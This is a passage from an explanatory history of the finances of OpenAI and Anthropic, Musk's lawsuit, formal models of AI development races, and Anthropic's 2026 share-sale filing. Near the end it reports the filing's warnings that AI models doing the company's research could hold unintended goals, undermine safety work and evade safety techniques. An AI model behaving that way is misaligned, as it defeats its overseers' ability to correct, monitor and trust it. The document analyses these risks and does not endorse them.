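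Scott had changed his mind by June 2019. In *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), an email exchange with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, he wrote that Microsoft had taken about six months to copy Google's language model BERT, even with Google's published design, because its own computer systems were inadequate. Google had meanwhile put similar models into its search engine and was working on bigger ones. Scott was "very, very worried" and thought Microsoft was several years behind. Nadella replied that this was why he wanted the deal, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the next month.

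OpenAI had no sales to justify that sum. In the spring of 2019 an interviewer asked Altman how OpenAI would earn money. Altman said that it had never made any revenue, had no plans to, and had made investors only a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. The audience laughed, but he said he meant it. Altman could not name a product, so he could not forecast income the way Thomas Midgley could in 1923, by multiplying gallons of leaded petrol by cents per gallon.

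Microsoft's expected profit was easier to see than OpenAI's. It already sold search, office software and cloud computing, and stood to lose business in all three if Google's models stayed ahead. In the decision formula, such a rival increases what a firm loses by staying out. Microsoft invested another $2 billion in OpenAI in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared the largest of these investments, Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. He was referring to IBM's partnership with the young Microsoft in the early days of the personal computer.

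A Microsoft memo of January 2023 projected a return of $92 billion on the company's full $13 billion investment in OpenAI. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero. The memo came after the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, so it is poor evidence of what Microsoft expected in 2019.

### From capped profit to public benefit corporation

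| From | Legal form | What investors could receive | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Nonprofit | Nothing | Freedom from any duty to make money |
| 2019 | Capped-profit company controlled by the nonprofit | Up to 100 times their money in the first round | Billions of dollars for computers and staff |
| 2025 | Public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit | Ordinary shares with no cap | Well-funded rivals, and investors who wanted ordinary shares |

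Under OpenAI's 2019 arrangement, an early investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. In a 2022 draft reply to Musk, which OpenAI later published, the company defended the arrangement by saying it had seen no other way to raise enough capital and still "give the AGI to humanity". The nonprofit's board could cancel all the shares if safety required it. Investors rarely accept such terms, but a cap of 100 times the investment is a weak restraint on the profit motive, because it matters only if the company succeeds on a scale that almost none reach.

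OpenAI's definition of success also became financial. Its 2018 charter described AGI as a highly autonomous system that does most economically valuable work better than people. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, so the two companies needed to agree on when OpenAI had built it. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit, the most that its earliest investors were entitled to. This is an absurd way to describe intelligence, but it makes sense as a contract term because it kept Microsoft's licence running until investors could be paid. The definition reflects OpenAI's financial obligations by 2023 more than its founders' reasons for starting it.

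In December 2024 OpenAI argued that investors supplying such large sums wanted ordinary shares. Altman added in May 2025 that the cap on investors' returns had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not when there were many strong companies. OpenAI had also planned to free the business from the nonprofit's control, but dropped that plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The restructuring took effect in October 2025. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI valued the nonprofit's shares at about $130 billion.

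This makes the nonprofit one of the richest charities in the world, as Nadella pointed out in court. He also acknowledged that he knew of no full-time employees it had before March 2026, and of no grants or research it had produced. The nonprofit kept formal control throughout, but by then most of the organisation's people and work were in the business.

### Anthropic's split from OpenAI

Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. They believed that AI would keep improving as developers gave it more computing power, and that somebody had to do much more to make it safe. In a 2024 interview, Amodei denied the popular story that they left because they objected to Microsoft's investment or to selling AI at all, pointing out that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3, OpenAI's language model.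 He said that arguing with somebody else's vision was unproductive and that it was better to leave with people he trusted.

Anthropic was a public benefit corporation from the start and raised $124 million in its first large funding round, in May 2021. It had no revenue, but its investors could see a possible business more clearly than Microsoft had in 2019, because OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 since 2020. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. Claude went on sale in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out. Holding Claude back for a year is good evidence that Anthropic cared about more than immediate profit, but the delay ended soon after OpenAI had shown how many people wanted a chatbot.

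No comparable collection of private letters exists for Anthropic, so the evidence for its founders' motives is mostly their own statements. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, Soares and Yudkowsky recall advising Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against pushing to build ever larger systems. They also recall telling Altman and Musk, before OpenAI existed, that founding it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. These are the recollections of opponents, but if they are accurate, all three men had heard the case against going ahead.

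### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in 2024, accusing them of enriching themselves by betraying a charity, and accused Microsoft of helping them. By then he owned xAI, a competitor he had started in March 2023. He asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit business. Ruwitch (2026) reports that the suit could also have forced OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit.

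The most damaging evidence came from Brockman's journal. In September 2017, while the founders were negotiating with Musk, he wrote: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" (Roytburg, *Musk vs. Altman*, 2026). He also worried that if he committed to the nonprofit and OpenAI became a company three months later, "then it was a lie". Brockman testified at the trial that his stake was worth almost $30 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026).

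OpenAI published longer extracts to show that Musk's lawyers had quoted selectively, and on some points they help its case. Notes from one of the 2017 calls show Musk discussing how to move from a nonprofit to some kind of company. Brockman wrote that taking the nonprofit from Musk and converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Sutskever said he could be happy in a nonprofit. But the extracts also contain Brockman's line that "the true answer is that we want him out". OpenAI replies that nobody lied to Musk, because Brockman and Sutskever never agreed to the commitments he wanted.

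On 18 May 2026, after about two hours' deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the advisory verdict the same day. The jury decided only the questions about timing, not the accusations themselves, according to The Decoder (2026). Musk announced an appeal. The outcome therefore does not show whether the founders deceived him. Even a ruling on the accusations might have revealed little about whether greed motivated them, because a donor generally has to show that the charity lied, and people can lie for unselfish reasons.

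The evidence shows that by 2017 at least two of the founders wanted to get rich and knew this was affecting their judgment. It also shows that Musk, who presents himself as the charity's defender, had wanted to own most of the company that replaced it.

### Greed, ideology, capitalism or wishful thinking

Merchant thinks that OpenAI was never the altruistic venture it claimed to be. He accepts that it had no business model, but argues that founding it served business purposes. In his account, Musk wanted to hold back Google, Altman wanted access to Musk and his wealthy circle, and the noble mission attracted researchers and favorable press. The emails partly support this. Musk wanted the launch announcement to appeal to the general public because there was "a lot of value" in having the public on OpenAI's side. Sutskever wrote in January 2016 that sharing research was the right strategy for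 recruitment, but that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI.

But the founders could have wanted to beat Google without expecting a profit. Musk gave tens of millions of dollars and received no shares, and OpenAI says he later turned shares down more than once. Merchant has to infer commercial aims in 2015 from rivalry and envy. His case is much stronger from the summer of 2017, when he can cite the founders' own words about equity and billions of dollars.

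Karen Hao, a journalist and the author of *Empire of AI* (2025), stresses ideology, an almost religious conviction that AGI is coming and that the right people must build it. This explains the early years better than money does. Researchers turned down higher pay, and donors gave money they would not get back. In July 2017 Sutskever predicted that robotics should be "completely solved" within three years and that there might be a real chance of AGI in as little as four, given the right algorithm. Those dates were far too early, but they look sincere because he wrote them in a private email to people who already agreed with him. Altman's promise to ask the machine for a business plan also makes sense only if he expected it to exist.

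Belief in AGI's power cannot fully explain why the founders started these companies, however, since Soares and Yudkowsky believe in it as firmly as anyone at OpenAI and conclude that nobody should build it. The founders also had to believe that they would handle AGI better than Google would. This second belief is much more flattering to them, and it is the one that justified raising money.

Garrison Lovely, a journalist who covers the industry, emphasizes capitalism. In his account, the founders' characters matter less than their sources of funding. Anyone who wanted to build AGI needed vast amounts of computing, and the people who could pay for it expected a return or wanted to protect a business. Google bought DeepMind within four years of its founding, OpenAI took investment from Microsoft in a similar time, and Anthropic took investors' money immediately. This explanation fits OpenAI's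 changes of legal form particularly well, since each one gave investors more when the company needed more from them.

Capitalism explains less about why the founders began. There was not yet much of a market for AGI, so the effort had to start with people who wanted it anyway. Microsoft's executives were lukewarm about OpenAI in early 2018, and Musk warned Brockman that investors would "run to the hills" when they heard OpenAI wanted $10 billion. Private capital was also not the only possibility. Brockman's July 2017 plan went from nonprofit to company to "government project", with question marks for the date of the last step.

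Soares and Yudkowsky think that explanations based purely on incentives are overdone. They accept that money and status play a part, and that an engineer may reason that somebody else would build the technology anyway, but they put more weight on ordinary optimism about a new project and on a working culture that has grown used to extreme risks. Amodei has estimated the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. They compare this with bridge engineers, who aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Even Amodei's lower figure is 10,000 times that limit. They also doubt that many executives fully believe what they say. In 2015 Altman said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that people who really expected their families to die would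 not talk like that.

Soares and Yudkowsky's reading fits the period before 2017, when too little money was involved to explain the founders' choices, and it resembles Midgley's confidence in a product that had already poisoned him. But it is very hard to test whether founders only half believe their own warnings. A founder who warns about extinction and goes ahead fits the reading, but so does one who sincerely thinks that a careful builder is safer than a careless one. Brockman had at least thought the problem through. In January 2018 he wrote to Musk that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI should not risk destroying the world in a close race. The habits of mind that Soares and Yudkowsky describe also don't explain why OpenAI's legal form changed when it did.

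In June 2025 Musk said that he had dragged his feet on AI because he did not want to make *Terminator* real, but then realised that it was happening whether he took part or not. "So you can either be a spectator or a participant," he said. "I'd rather be a participant." He added that even if AI turned out badly, he would like to be alive to see it. This sounds more like ambition and curiosity than greed. Altman had also argued to him ten years earlier that somebody would build AI anyway, before either of them could expect any revenue.

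Musk's actions do not fit his story of reluctance. In 2017 he tried to take control of OpenAI, and in 2018 he left to pursue AGI at Tesla. In March 2023, the month he started xAI, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. By then ChatGPT had shown that there was a market. He gave his explanation two years after founding xAI, and he may prefer it to the alternatives.

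Public statements do not reliably show motive, because a warning about extinction can be sincere and still attract idealistic researchers, worried donors and newspaper coverage. Soares and Yudkowsky suspect that in 2015 such a warning could bring in tens of millions of dollars from funders who took the danger more seriously than the founders did. As they point out, this has no bearing on whether the danger is real. Private letters are better evidence of motive, but the correspondents were often trying to persuade each other. Even close colleagues could be unsure of each other's motives. In September 2017, after working with Altman for nearly two years, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that they did not understand why he wanted to be chief executive, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation.

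## Models of competition to build dangerous AI

OpenAI's founders argued that Google would build AGI if they did not. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had formally modelled this kind of rivalry two years before OpenAI existed. Such models can show how much danger competition would create among teams that all understand the risk and prefer to avoid a disaster, though they cannot show what any founder was thinking.

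In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Whatever precautions the other teams took, that AI works with probability equal to the winning team's s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

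A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A company can have an e of 1 without hating its rivals. If it cares only about its own money and would go bankrupt if it lost the race, a disaster would leave it no worse off than losing.

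### Two teams

Suppose there are two teams, with µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. Both start at a safety level of 0.8. If one cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, because its AI works 80% of the time and a rival's success is worth nothing. The higher chance of winning is therefore worth 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds 0.01 to the chance of disaster, an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team benefits from cutting safety, and its rival has the same incentive.

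Neither team benefits from cutting safety further once both reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss from another cut are both 0.005. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had kept to full safety.

In general, a small cut gains a team s × e/µ and costs it 1/n for each unit of safety given up. Setting these equal gives

s = µ/(e × n)

or full safety if the result is above 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so its own recklessness is less likely to matter, while the gain from cutting a corner stays the same. Five teams would settle at a safety level of 0.2, with an 80% chance of disaster. More hostility raises the gain from winning. If e falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions. They also do so if µ rises to 2, because their capabilities then usually differ by so much that a small cut rarely changes who wins.

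The result changes when each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. A weak team can then hope to win only by taking large risks, and stronger teams cut safety in response. When two teams are fully hostile, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, so even the strongest possible team reaches a safety level of only 0.5.

When everyone's capability is public, the danger depends on how far ahead the leader is. A follower that is behind by 0.1 can overtake only by setting its safety more than 0.1 below the leader's. If e = 1, the follower gets nothing from losing, so it will do this whenever it would still have some safety left. The leader can prevent this only by reducing its own safety to 0.1. A close race is therefore extremely dangerous, while a leader that is ahead by 0.6 can keep its safety at 0.6.

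Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

In every column, the danger is lowest when teams have no information about capabilities. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and µ is large, because the winner is then more likely to be a highly capable team that had little need to take risks.

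### When companies can cooperate on safety

Both teams in the example would gain from agreeing to be careful. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked when companies could make such an agreement work. All three were at OpenAI at the time. Suppose a company thinks there is a probability p that its rival will be careful. Let a be its payoff if both are careful, b if only it is, c if only the rival is, and d if neither is. It should be careful if

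p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Suppose the two hostile teams above, still ignorant of their capabilities, can choose only full safety or a level of 0.5. Each team's payoffs are then:

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Team is careful | a = 0.50 | b = 0.13 |
| Team cuts corners | c = 0.44 | d = 0.25 |

A team does best by being careful if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be too. Askell and colleagues list five changes that encourage teams to be careful: more trust (a higher p), a larger reward when both are careful, a smaller loss for a team that is careful alone, a smaller gain for one that cuts corners alone, and a worse result when both cut corners. Regulation and liability work mainly through the last two. If a fine took 0.1 from the payoff of any team that cut corners, each would need to be only about 13% sure that its rival would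 be careful.

Small cuts to safety are harder to prevent. A team that reduces its safety to 0.8 while its rival stays at 1 has an expected payoff of 0.54, more than the 0.5 it gets by keeping the agreement. Trust doesn't help, because the team gains most by cheating a rival it knows will be careful. An agreement therefore needs a standard precise enough to catch small breaches. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that real cooperation comes in degrees and that companies may be unable to tell whether a rival is keeping an agreement.

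They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from reaching the market early, don't compete by cutting safety. They answer that regulators, courts and customers already make drug companies pay for many of their failures. Industries can also police themselves, but this seems to work best when a government backs it. For example, the nuclear industry's own inspection body, which can call on the federal regulator to impose sanctions, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's scheme.

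### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As in the earlier model, adding firms increases both spending on speed and the risk of catastrophe. The paper also finds that above a critical number of firms, they continue to race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

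Unlike a firm in the single-firm decision formula from the start of this history, a firm competing to build dangerous AI cannot avoid a bad project's losses by staying out, because a rival's catastrophe would destroy it too. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that such a firm may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation but continue to build. Their requests need not be altruistic, because a rule that slowed every firm would make their own companies safer and better off. Critics suspect that these executives want regulation to protect established firms from new competitors.

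*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up AI development. Its model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Reaching the end of this period early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe would wipe out all the laboratories. Safety research receives 5% of computing power throughout, so slower development gives it more time to work.

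| Case | Computing spent on capability | Length of period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing, with a head start half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The rule in the last row would earn the laboratories the most money in total, with no weight given to outsiders' deaths or customers' gains. So on Gan's assumptions, three entirely selfish companies would want to go almost four times as slowly if they could make a binding agreement.

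The three laboratories race because each month of delay costs a single laboratory far more than it costs the group. The group should accept another month of delay if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which offsets the cost of waiting for profits. A laboratory acting alone requires a reduction of 0.75 points, because it counts only the loss of its own business in a catastrophe and ignores the losses of the other two. Its fear of losing the prize adds another 7.5 points, bringing the required reduction to 8.25 points.

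These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the value of a head start so that the laboratories would race at that speed, so the conclusion that competition explains the speed is partly built in. Competition accounts for about 91% of the extra risk if one removes the contest first, but about 39% if one first removes the laboratories' disregard for each other's losses. The common rule is also close to a complete halt in capability research, which no company has proposed for commercial reasons.

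In the model, if a regulator made every laboratory spend 25% of its computing on safety, the laboratories would raise capability research to 75% by taking computing away from serving customers. The risk would fall from 75% to 54%, much less than under a rule that limited speed.

### Slowing down out of self-interest

In Gan's model, each laboratory picks one pace and keeps to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster can occur that ends both firms' profits. Each firm's profit rises with its own progress at a rate α and falls with its rival's progress at a rate β.

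Let λ be the typical rate of disaster in an all-out race. Three things can happen:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a slower pace.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − g)α, they may either race or slow down, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, slowing down is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. When the firms slow down, a leader that is not too far ahead of safety pauses until safety and its rival catch up, and then both firms advance only as fast as safety does. They do this without a signed agreement. Between the two boundaries, each firm can hold back because it expects a race if it doesn't.

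This gives some formal support to Garfinkel's argument that danger deters builders. It also gives a reason for hope that the older models lack, because selfish firms can restrain each other if they see the danger and can respond to each other's moves. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms know the disaster rate, λ, and agree on it. A company that believed λ was 0.3 when it was really 2 would race. The history of boilers and leaded petrol gives little reason to expect companies to estimate λ well.

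### An experiment with human players

Few researchers have tested these ideas on people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of players choose between safe and unsafe development. Their main analysis covers 338 people. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more right away, but it increased the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round.

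Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, contrary to the researchers' prediction. A player's general attitude to risk did not predict unsafe choices either. The best predictor was the rival's last move. In the fullest versions of the analysis, an unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafe development next. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but despite the study's title, the evidence for this is weaker, because the effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

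Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. The players were not executives, and they risked only their own winnings. Still, the result resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, where each team cuts safety step by step because the other has. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a rerun of the experiment with leading language models, which followed more extreme strategies than people did.

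### How realistic the assumptions are

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck, so that a slightly better team is only slightly more likely to win. They find that races are usually less dangerous when small leads matter less, and the fourth row of Gan's results is consistent with this.

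AI does not look like a contest that one company wins outright. Askell and colleagues point out that late entrants often do better than pioneers because they can copy what the pioneers did, and that an AI race may have no finish line. Thomson-Houston's late entry into alternating current did it little harm, and Altman cited the number of strong AI companies as a reason to drop OpenAI's profit cap. A lead could become much more decisive if progress were sudden, since a company with cyber weapons ten years ahead of everyone else's might be able to cripple its rivals. But companies can race even without the prospect of a single winner. In Gan's main case, a laboratory a year ahead of two others wins the prize only 55% of the time, and all three still race.

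The models disagree about whether companies should know one another's progress. Armstrong and colleagues find that such knowledge is dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is worse than private knowledge only when small leads nearly decide the race. Otherwise, public knowledge shows many teams that they are too far apart to bother competing hard. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm with a hidden AI model can build a long lead before its rival notices. When the risk is moderate, the two firms can sustain a slow pace only if new AI models become public soon enough.

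The disagreement comes mostly from timing. Teams that choose their level of safety once can use information only to see how close the race is, whereas firms that compete repeatedly can also use it to check on each other. AI companies are much closer to the second case, because they release models several times a year and adjust to each other's releases. They also keep stronger models in-house, which is the secrecy Fudenberg and Koh warn about.

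Preventing ordinary faults often helps a company compete, although in all the race models safety slows a company down or at least does not attract customers. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes the possibility that developers who skip precautions are found out and lose their market. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies firms that buy access to one company's language model and build products on it. A travel agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice loses money and reputation. If it makes the chatbot safer, its costs fall and it takes customers from its competitors. Firms in this model spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit because they want to take business from rivals, the same motive that makes Gan's laboratories hurry.

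The company that makes the underlying model may still spend too little on safety, because it must bargain over fees with its customers and cannot collect the full value of its safety work. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks, which makes the result less reassuring. A customer can tell that a chatbot is rude or wrong, but has no experience of a catastrophe to judge by and would bear only a tiny part of the harm. The market may therefore reward a company for polite and accurate products while giving it almost no reason to prevent the accidents that the race models describe.

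Whether developers would suffer in the disaster matters just as much. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that Armstrong and colleagues give every firm a payoff of 0 after a disaster, so all of them suffer equally. *To regulate or not* (2019), by Han and others, assumes instead that the risk falls only on the developer who behaved unsafely. Neither model accounts for harm to people outside the race.

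Human extinction would fit the first assumption, but a smaller catastrophe, such as an AI system shutting down a country's power grid, would fit neither. Most of the harm would fall on the public, the company responsible might be unable to pay the damages, and its rivals might gain its customers. They would have much less reason to restrain it than rivals do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The race models therefore probably understate the danger from accidents that companies could survive.

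### Accepting risk without a rival

Competition is not the only reason to run a risk of catastrophe. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers a single decision-maker who cares about everyone alive and has no competitor. Using AI makes consumption grow at a rate g but carries a chance δ each year of ending human life. Let v(c) be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, for someone who consumes c. One more year of AI is worthwhile as long as δ × v(c) is less than g, so the decision-maker should stop at the level of consumption c* where

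v(c*) = g/δ

In the United States, a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year and the risk is 1% a year. The expected loss from another year is 1% of 6, or 0.06 of a year's consumption, and the gain is 0.10, so the decision-maker goes ahead. As people grow richer, they value life more, and the decision-maker stops when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption.

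The time v takes to reach 10 depends on how much people gain from being richer. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to their well-being, it takes 40 years. Consumption is then 55 times higher, and the accumulated risk of extinction is 33%. If extra income matters less as people approach a ceiling on well-being, a common assumption in economics, the decision-maker stops using AI after four and a half years and accepts a 4% risk. If the danger is 2% a year, the expected loss is 0.12 from the beginning, which exceeds the gain, so AI is not worth using at all.

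Jones chose the 1% and 2% only for illustration, and the small difference between them changes the answer from 40 years to none. The model still supports the more modest point that accepting some risk does not prove recklessness or greed. Jones also finds that much larger risks become tolerable if AI could greatly extend people's lives. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* develops this idea by considering only people who already exist. Without superintelligence, these people will eventually die of something else, so the paper compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition and concludes that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

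Unlike Jones's decision-maker, a company would not weigh every life and every gain in living standards. People would also disagree about the gamble, because the poor have more to gain from growth than the rich.

The model also leaves out the option of paying to make AI safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. On that basis, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the danger is justified in most of the scenarios the paper considers, even without giving any weight to future generations.

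## Investors, revenue and legal liability at AI companies, 2023–2026

The modellers had to assume a figure in every race model for what a company gains by winning. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company must file before it sells shares to the public, gives some real figures. Anthropic filed it on 26 October and had amended it three times by 17 November.

### What Anthropic earns and owes

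Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

| 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| April–June | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| July–September | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

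Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing that it rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts, and on a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations. The charge used no cash, and without it the company would have made about $1.4 billion. Most of the $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of the year was an accounting effect. Anthropic had raised money by selling notes that could turn into shares, and as the shares became more valuable it had to record the increase as a cost. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a frequent critic of the AI companies, puts cash flow for those six months at plus $3.9 billion and calculates that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

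Anthropic roughly breaks even on products it already sells, and its revenue is growing fast, so the expected profit (B in the decision formula) is no longer the "soft promise" that Altman made to OpenAI's investors in 2019.

Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion over the next two decades, nearly all of it on computing, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September, slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate. The company orders capacity well before it expects to use it, so it is betting that sales will keep growing.

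The contracts make delay expensive. When Anthropic kept Claude off the market in 2022, it had no customers to lose and fairly small bills. If it held back a major model now, it would still owe its suppliers tens of billions of dollars. But the November share sale brought in about $117 billion after costs. Added to the $131 billion, that would cover more than three years of computing bills at the coming year's level, even with no revenue. Anthropic can therefore afford to wait for some months, and the greater risk is that customers would move to a rival.

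Anthropic's main rivals, OpenAI and Google, are also large. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the company's annualised revenue at more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, up from about $2 billion in 2023. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had put its computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $132 billion in 2025 on revenue of about $403 billion, most of it from advertising. Google can pay for AI research out of that profit, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic need fast-growing sales or new investors.

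### The share sale

On 17 November Anthropic expected to charge between $70 and $78 a share. It charged $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Oreskovic (2026) in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. Anthropic (2026) announced three days later that it had raised $93.5 billion in the public offering and another $26.0 billion in a private sale to seven technology companies. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* calls the public offering the largest in history. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, briefly valuing Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, and closed the next day at $88.91.

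Five of the seven private buyers sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Broadcom, for example, supplies equipment, offers to lend Anthropic money to pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of the shares. Such a supplier profits from both its sales and its shares when Anthropic expands. Google is a supplier, a shareholder and a competitor. After the sale it owned 13.4% of Anthropic, and Amazon owned 14.6%. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a stake like Google's reduces enmity because the owner gets something if its rival wins, though Google's stake would be poor compensation for losing its search business.

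Some of the money comes with commercial conditions. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google could make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. Zinner found no sign that suppliers had used their contracts to pressure Anthropic, but a revenue target gives managers a reason to release products on time even if nobody asks them to.

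### What Anthropic told investors about the danger

Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a document of roughly 300. Anthropic also warns that AI systems could take harmful actions "independently and at scale without human intervention". Its models already write a large and growing share of its code and do a growing amount of its research, including safety research. If those models had unintended goals, they could undermine the work or pass on flaws to later models. The models have also become better at evading some safety techniques, and Anthropic expects that their behavior may become harder to measure.

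Yet the company intends to hand over more of the research to AI. According to Mowshowitz, its central business plan is to "close the loop" by having AI systems improve their successors, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. In the amendment of 2 November, it added that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. On 10 November, it said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

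The plan fits the competitive explanation well, since Anthropic describes a danger and then cites a rival as the reason to accept it. But a prospectus is also a sales document. Investors who are paying $1.5 trillion for a company want to hear that it will improve its products faster than anyone else, so the claim about rivals helps sell shares whether or not it is true.

The warnings are weak evidence of what the managers believe. Under American securities law, a company is liable to investors for important errors and omissions in a registration statement even if it was careful, so its lawyers have a strong reason to list every danger they can think of. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic played the danger down by mentioning extinction only briefly and sounding as much like a normal company as possible. His criticism has some merit, because a reader of the filing would not guess that Anthropic's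 chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more.

### Who controls Anthropic

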